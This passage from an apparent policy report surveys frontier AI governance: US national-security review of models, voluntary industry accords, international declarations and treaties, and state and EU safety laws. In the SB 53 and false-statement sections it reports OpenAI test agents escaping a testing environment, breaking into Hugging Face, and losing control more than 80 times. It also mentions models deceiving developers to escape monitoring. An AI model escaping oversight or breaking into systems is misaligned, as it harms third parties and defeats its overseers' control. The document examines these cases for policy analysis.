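The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the export controls on Anthropic. Semafor also reported a practical concern that companies that officials had not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

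Part of the secrecy is defensible. A published benchmark would reveal to foreign intelligence agencies what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish the deadlines, the names of the people who decide and how to appeal without disclosing any test questions. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

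### The accord and the November releases

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

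"They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The Fable case shows that this can work up to a point, since Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. But Amazon could not have taken Fable 5 offline. A company that finds a rival's mistake needs to report it to someone with enforcement power, and may be tempted to exaggerate.

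In early December the signers agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make the promises easier to check but do not establish what happens to a company that misses one.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, after the accord but before its first deadlines. It kept the division between the two models from June, but access to Mythos was no longer limited to a small group of partners. Security teams and life scientists could apply through two verification programmes. Anthropic describes its own vetting and testing for Mythos 5.2 and mentions no government approval. The NSA may have examined the model for 30 days, or it may not have examined it at all.

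Anthropic had also come to restrict some capabilities of an ordinary model, Opus 5.5. Security teams could apply to use its advanced cyber capabilities. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. An ordinary model had overtaken a restricted one within months. At that pace, a lab can't protect the public for long by restricting only one exceptional model. It has to decide, for every strong model it sells, who may use it without the safeguards.

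### Was this a licensing system?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order had made approval before release mandatory. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, called it "soft compliance" because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

The government now has much of a licensing authority's power to block a release, without the published criteria, fixed deadlines and right of appeal that normally come with it. The administration can correctly reply that the order expressly rules out licensing, that the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to its limits. But a lab planning a launch has to consider what officials can do if it refuses, and labs have known that since June 12.

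Those missing parts matter more because the government has other disputes with the companies it reviews. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that, under secret rules, officials could delay a critic's model or give their allies early access without outsiders being able to tell. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

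Anthropic's position is surprisingly close to that, given that the company had just lost access to its own product. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that the same rules should bind every frontier developer. OpenAI also wants Congress to set a national standard, but one that replaces the states' AI laws. Anthropic opposes overriding those laws unless the federal version is at least as strong. The administration has so far relied on voluntary agreements and its existing powers, which let it make and reverse decisions faster than Congress could.

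### Who was outside the system

These decisions applied to European users, who had no part in them. The June directive cut them off along with everyone else, and when Mythos 5 returned on June 26, only American organisations could use it. In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to requests for comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Britain's testers had helped examine Fable 5 before its launch, but their government had no say in whether British companies could keep using it. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the American measures as a problem of AI sovereignty, because a country that depends on another's models can lose access to them through a decision it had no part in.

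Neither Anthropic nor the US government controlled the alternatives to Fable 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones abroad. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to another model that evening, and the directive did not restrict what Moonshot offered.

The August framework excludes open-weight models, and its text reportedly rules out reading it as a restriction on them after release. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early limits on such models, arguing that the models increase competition and help defenders. Officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Including them would let the government test American open-weight models before release, but it would not oblige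 developers in China to submit theirs.

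## What can an international forum require, and of whom?

Rules that cover both American and Chinese developers need agreement between governments. International forums exist to reach such agreements, but none of the AI forums can impose a legal duty on a state that refuses it, and none can send inspectors to a lab.

The table lists the main agreements so far, roughly from the least binding to the most.

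| Agreement | Legal status | Who accepted it | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Political statements | Governments, in varying numbers | Nobody | Criticism |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promises | 16 companies at first | Anyone who reads what the companies publish | Criticism |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Political commitment | OECD members and some other countries | The OECD, by reviewing national policies | Criticism from other governments |
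| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Organisations that choose to report | Readers of the reports | Criticism |
| OECD guidelines for multinational enterprises | Recommendations to companies, but governments must run a complaints office | OECD members and some other countries | National Contact Points | A critical public statement and, in a few countries, loss of government support |
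| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Treaty, not in force in October 2026 | 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | None set by the treaty; states negotiate |

### Summit declarations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but none of them had to pass a law or test a model.

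According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds. These would define when a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, pose severe risks without added safeguards. A shared threshold would keep each company from choosing one that suits its own products. But the nations promised only to work on thresholds, and China did not join them. The summits have little power beyond hosting discussion. In a statement from Seoul, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders valued them as a forum to "advance discussion" on AI governance.

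About 60 countries signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, and neither faced any penalty.

A year later, both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They include China and the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all these governments could accept was unlikely to require much of them. It mostly "takes note of" or "recognises" other projects, such as a charter on access to AI, a shared collection of security tools and a playbook for training workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration does not mention the shared risk thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to develop.

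At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and creates no body with authority over anyone, so the United States could endorse it without accepting global governance. Fortune (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

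These declarations are still of some use, because they record which risks governments were willing to name together and campaigners can quote them to ministers. The summits also let governments ask company executives for promises in person, and the Seoul summit produced a much more demanding text that way.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also joined. The Chinese company, Zhipu, made the commitments even though its government did not join the ministers' statement. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

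Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It asks a company to do four main things:

1. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and give specific examples.
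3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
4. Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

If no safeguards can achieve that, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government declaration from any of the summits makes so strong a commitment. The companies' promise covers development as well as release, so on its face it would require a lab to abandon a dangerous model that nobody outside the lab had heard of.

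The weakness is that each lab sets its own threshold, runs the tests and judges its own safeguards, although it should take advice on the threshold from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. Suppose the lab that built Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, sets its threshold at substantial help to a novice making a pathogen. Tests show that Heron can give such help, so the lab adds a filter, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model. The lab has followed the procedure even if most outside experts think the filter is poor.

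The text also lets a company report very little. The company must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance, so it can meet this requirement by stating that they don't. It may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. It should share more with its home government, again "as appropriate".

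Companies may also change their approach if they give their reasons in public. Some flexibility makes sense, since nobody in 2024 knew how best to test a model for these dangers, but it makes it harder to hold companies to the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its reasons when it replaced its promise to pause, which is arguably all this clause requires.

The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap, because it covers only general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer a year behind could therefore say its model falls outside the promise, even if the model is more dangerous than any that existed when the companies signed. This matters most for open-weight models, which are often somewhat behind the leaders.

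Despite these gaps, the Seoul commitments let outsiders use a company's published thresholds to embarrass it. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Whether companies kept these promises is a separate question.

#### The New Delhi commitments

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two voluntary pledges by companies, announced in New Delhi in February 2026. In one, companies promised to improve public understanding of how people use AI in practice, to inform policy on subjects such as jobs. In the other, they promised to improve the testing of AI in different languages and cultural settings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the pledges on February 19 (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*,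 2026).

The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. All seven foreign companies had also signed in Seoul.

These subjects are worthwhile, since a safety filter tested only in English may fail in Tamil, and labs have data on workplace AI use that labour ministries lack. But neither pledge sets a threshold or specifies when a company must hold back a model, so a lab could keep both and still release something very dangerous. The New Delhi pledges left the Seoul commitments in place but did not fix their gaps.

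### The OECD's principles and reports

The OECD's AI Principles are less demanding of companies than the Seoul text, but the OECD has a permanent staff and regularly follows up. The principles call for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Other parts cover what governments should do, such as invest in research and prepare workers for changes in their jobs.

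In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the principles, ministers of the G20 group of large economies endorsed a set drawn from them. This extended the principles to China, India and Russia, which had not adopted the OECD's version. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and countries that accepted the principles only through the G20 did not join the OECD's system of review by doing so.

In that system, governments tell the OECD what they have done, and an OECD committee reports on progress to the OECD's council. The OECD also maintains a public database of national AI policies. Officials can compare their country with its neighbours, and those with nothing to report may be embarrassed. But a government can adopt a good national strategy that a company based there ignores, and this kind of monitoring would record the strategy but not the company's failure to follow it.

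The OECD uses the Hiroshima reporting framework to ask companies directly for information. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies, then chaired by Japan, agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It covers subjects including testing, security, incident reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to complete it.

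Every organisation answers the same questions, so a reader can compare two labs' answers, which is difficult with safety frameworks that each lab designs for itself. But labs can choose not to take part, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers it publishes. If Heron's lab writes that independent experts test its models before release, a reader can't tell from the form how long the experts had.

### Taking a complaint to a National Contact Point

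The OECD also has a complaints procedure, which few people associate with AI. Its guidelines for multinational enterprises cover companies' conduct at home and abroad, on subjects from bribery to human rights. The guidelines are only recommendations to companies, but governments that adhere to them are bound to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints. A 2023 revision made clear that companies should check for harm when they develop, sell or use technology.

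Suppose a foreign welfare agency uses Heron to decide who receives payments, and it wrongly cuts off hundreds of disabled people. A charity that represents them could complain to a contact point, saying the lab had sold Heron without checking how it would affect them. If the contact point decided that the complaint deserved further examination, it would offer to mediate. The lab and the charity might agree on changes, such as a human check on every refusal. If the lab declined to take part or the talks failed, the contact point would publish a statement, which might include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding that the lab had not followed the guidelines.

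The office can't order the lab to attend, pay compensation or switch Heron off, but a few governments attach consequences to its statements. In 2015 Canada withdrew its trade promotion services abroad from China Gold, a mining company that had refused to take part in a complaint about a mine in Tibet. Losing that support would matter to a company that relies on its embassy to win contracts, but it might not matter to a frontier lab with more customers than it can serve.

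A contact point may also be unable to get the evidence it needs. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point criticised Gamma for lacking adequate human rights policies but could not establish that the company had supplied Bahrain. It had no power to search Gamma's files. A complaint about an AI lab would often run into the same problem, because the lab holds the test results and logs.

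The procedure works best when a harm has identifiable victims and the company wants to settle. It is too slow to stop a release, since a case can easily take more than a year, and it does little to prevent a catastrophe. China does not adhere to the guidelines, so it has no contact point to hear a complaint about a Chinese lab's conduct in China.

### The treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It binds states, which then have to adopt laws or other measures at home, so a lab can't join or breach it.

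The treaty's strictest rules concern governments. Each party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must require systems to undergo risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before their first use. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, though they don't have to impose one.

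For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) already differ. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A company that operates in all three places could therefore face different duties under the same treaty.

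Several of the treaty's exclusions matter a great deal for frontier models. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would apply if a city in a member country used Heron to allocate housing, but it would probably require little while Heron was still in training or while engineers were using it inside the lab to build its successor.

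Parties must report within two years of joining, and regularly after that, on what they have done. They meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. Each party must also have an independent national body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. If two states disagree, they negotiate or use another peaceful method that both accept. The treaty creates no international court and no fines, so its force in practice depends on the national bodies.

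#### Is it in force?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI was not in force in late October 2026. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures, including those of Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Signing mainly signals an intention to join. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it takes on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying. The EU ratified on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch treaty database listed no other ratification as of October 23.

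The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three. The treaty therefore needs four more, including at least three from member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once the fifth ratification is in. Even if four countries had ratified on December 5, 2026, it would not have entered into force until April 1, 2027.

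Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed the convention, so there are enough countries that could ratify it. US ratification is much less certain, given what the US delegate said in New Delhi. Until the United States ratifies, the convention will not bind any government with direct power over the leading American labs, though the EU can still regulate what those labs sell in Europe.

### What the United Nations can do without giving orders

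Many countries had no part in most of these agreements. A UN advisory body examined seven prominent initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. The New Delhi Declaration has since brought in many new countries, but a government that signs a finished text may have had little influence over its content.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to all member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report that is meant to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. It met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next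 meeting is due in New York in 2027.

Neither body can require a lab to hand over test results or a government to pass a law, but the panel can make some arguments harder to defend. If one government says that AI already helps amateurs make pathogens and another calls this a scare story, experts from both countries can set out the experimental findings in a report. Such reports matter most to governments that can't afford their own AI testers and would otherwise rely on what the labs tell them.

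The panel on climate change is the usual model. It has never been able to order anyone to cut emissions, but its first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate treaty two years later. The UN's AI panel has a harder job because an annual report may describe models that labs have already replaced. It also overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. But the General Assembly appoints the AI panel's members, so governments that distrust a report started by Britain may listen to the panel.

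The dialogue's main power is over the agenda. Delegates can press for time on a neglected subject, such as models that work badly in African languages, and the chairs' summary records where governments seem close to agreement. Other forums can then take up those points or ignore them. The United States, which has the most to tell the UN about frontier models, was among the countries least willing to give it a role, and voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

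### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a new agreement through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that AI may be approaching a point at which it can improve itself with little or no human direction. Burnham wants governments to accept the principle that humans must always keep control, and to agree on four "guardrails" in a Manchester Compact:

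- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third would add most to existing agreements. Under the Seoul commitments, a company decides whether to involve outsiders, while the compact would give independent experts a definite role. But the compact is only a proposal, and Burnham has not said who would choose the experts, whether they could examine a model during training, or what would happen if they found a lab's safeguards inadequate. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami,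 and these may answer some of these questions.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact. It includes the United States, China and the EU, and it has already endorsed one set of AI principles. But its members work by consensus, and its declarations are political commitments, so a compact would need national laws before anyone could enforce it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. The United States is the harder of the two to predict. In September its government asked its leading labs to accept independent audits, so it may not object to the substance of a compact, but it has repeatedly objected to letting an international body supervise them.

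Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Parliament could require independent checks of at least one leading developer without waiting for other countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other governments may also find it odd that Britain is asking for a rule it has not adopted itself. The best argument for waiting is that a purely British rule might push research abroad, and that if twenty governments each write their own, labs will spend their time on paperwork instead of safety.

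### Are weak agreements worth having?

Critics of these forums have plenty of evidence. When everyone must agree, the least willing participant decides how demanding the text can be. In New Delhi, governments won American and Chinese support for a declaration that required almost nothing of either country. Tougher demands might have driven both away, since membership is voluntary. States can also agree mainly to do what they already intended, an objection that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about treaties.

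Governments and companies seem less willing to make a strong promise if it can be enforced. The Council of Europe's convention will be legally binding, but its drafters left out defence and most unreleased models, and let each state choose how to treat private companies. The Seoul commitments have no legal force, yet on paper they would require a company to abandon a model it had spent billions on.

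Defenders of non-binding agreements reply that they help shape later laws. The clearest example is the definition of an AI system that the OECD revised in 2023. The Council of Europe's treaty uses this non-binding definition almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act has a very similar one. A definition determines which products a law covers, so matching definitions make compliance much easier for companies that sell in several countries. Similarly, California and the EU now have rules on safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul.

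Soft agreements are also much quicker. The 16 companies accepted the Seoul text within months of the Bletchley summit. The convention opened for signature the same year and was still waiting for ratifications more than two years later. By then, labs had replaced their best models several times. A voluntary text also lets people find out that an idea works badly before a legislature writes it into law.

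These arguments are good if someone does go on to write the law. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. The danger is that a promise may replace those measures. A minister who has just announced a major agreement has less reason to fight the industry over a bill, and a company can point to its signature when anyone proposes one.

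Specific text is much easier to turn into law. A legislator can make "publish your thresholds and say what you will do when a model reaches them" a legal duty with fairly little rewriting, but can do little with a declaration that takes note of a playbook. Forums that can't compel anyone would therefore do better to agree on a few duties that a court could later understand, even if fewer countries sign.

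## When can a court or regulator enforce these promises?

In September 2025 California turned one of the main Seoul promises into a legal duty. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large AI developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

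A promise can also become enforceable without a law written for it. If a company tells customers or investors that it follows a safety rule and it doesn't, those customers or investors may be able to treat the promise as a false statement. A company can also put a promise in a contract, or make it to a government in return for something it wants, as OpenAI did when it restructured. The European Union instead imposes broad duties by law and lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they have met them.

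| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
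| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | State attorney general, among others | $2,500 per violation | Long before AI |

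### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds. It requires a company to explain its approach to outside testing, but not to hire a particular tester or accept the result.

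When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

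*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says it relies on companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

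The incident rules had an early test in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it to the state. That is a serious defect in a law meant to give officials early evidence, because near misses can reveal a danger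 before it causes a catastrophe.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version, signed on March 27, 2026, closely resembles California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California.

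The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But they also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could use that authority to specify what an adequate incident report contains, whereas in California much of that will depend on the cases the attorney general brings. As of early December 2026, nobody can enforce the New York law, because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

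The federal government has tried to displace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge any that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Such an order directs agencies but doesn't repeal state statutes. Congress could override the state laws (pre-emption), and a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

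That fight was still going on in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though a federal standard might follow. California has allowed for one, since its Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

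### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the European market to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Whatever the developer has promised, it must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents without undue delay.

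The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and go ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company has to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Europeans therefore can't demand some documents that Californians may be able to read.

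Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the EU AI Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that departs from the Code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act but isn't automatically fined.

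The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It is the only enforcer in the table with a power over release written specifically for AI models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

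### Who may report a breach?

None of these enforcers watches a lab's tests as they happen, so each depends heavily on insiders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer to punish or gag a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Protection for reporting such a danger can cover a release that is dangerous but legal, which older whistleblower laws mostly did not. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

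SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming test result would not qualify, and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A whistleblower who wins can get a court order and attorneys' fees, but not damages (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025).

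California already protected ordinary employees who report violations of law to the authorities. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its safety framework, so the older protection now also covers employees who report such a breach, even if SB 53 doesn't name them.

New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also covers contractors and former staff, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act. This protection for going public is close to the most disputed demand in the 2024 letter from AI company employees. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general and federal authorities, among others, but not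 to journalists.

### False statements

Consumer-protection law is older and broader than any of these statutes. Courts and regulators can use it to punish a company that misleads people about what it does, though it doesn't require a company to make any particular promise.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in its caption. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

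California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends partly on whether the court counts a misleading page as one violation or as one for every customer it misled. A court order could matter more than the money, since OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it ignored the order.

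OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Boone also reported that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbot (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Those cases are more about what ChatGPT told its users than whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

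California's case was less than three weeks old on December 5, but the investigation behind it had already produced information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details despite his subpoenas. The state can ask a judge to compel the company to answer, an option that outside critics who grade companies don't have.

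In the United States, investors can recover damages from a company that sells shares to the public if its registration document contains a materially false statement, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Regulators can bring a separate case. Anthropic described its safety threshold in such a document, which exposes it to more legal risk than a blog post would. However, the statement has to matter to a reasonable investor and be specific enough to prove false, so a general claim such as "We take safety seriously" would rarely qualify.

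A lab can sue a user who breaks its terms of use, but those terms usually give customers no right to enforce the lab's safety framework. A customer such as a hospital chain or a government agency can negotiate that right. If its contract requires the lab to test every update before installing it, the customer can sue when the lab skips a test, without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Heron crosses its threshold

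Suppose the lab that built Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, has worldwide revenue of $20 billion. In its published framework, the lab promises that if Heron can substantially help a novice make a pathogen, it will not release the model until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing. Heron can give such help, and the filter blocks only 80%, but the chief executive releases the model in January 2027.

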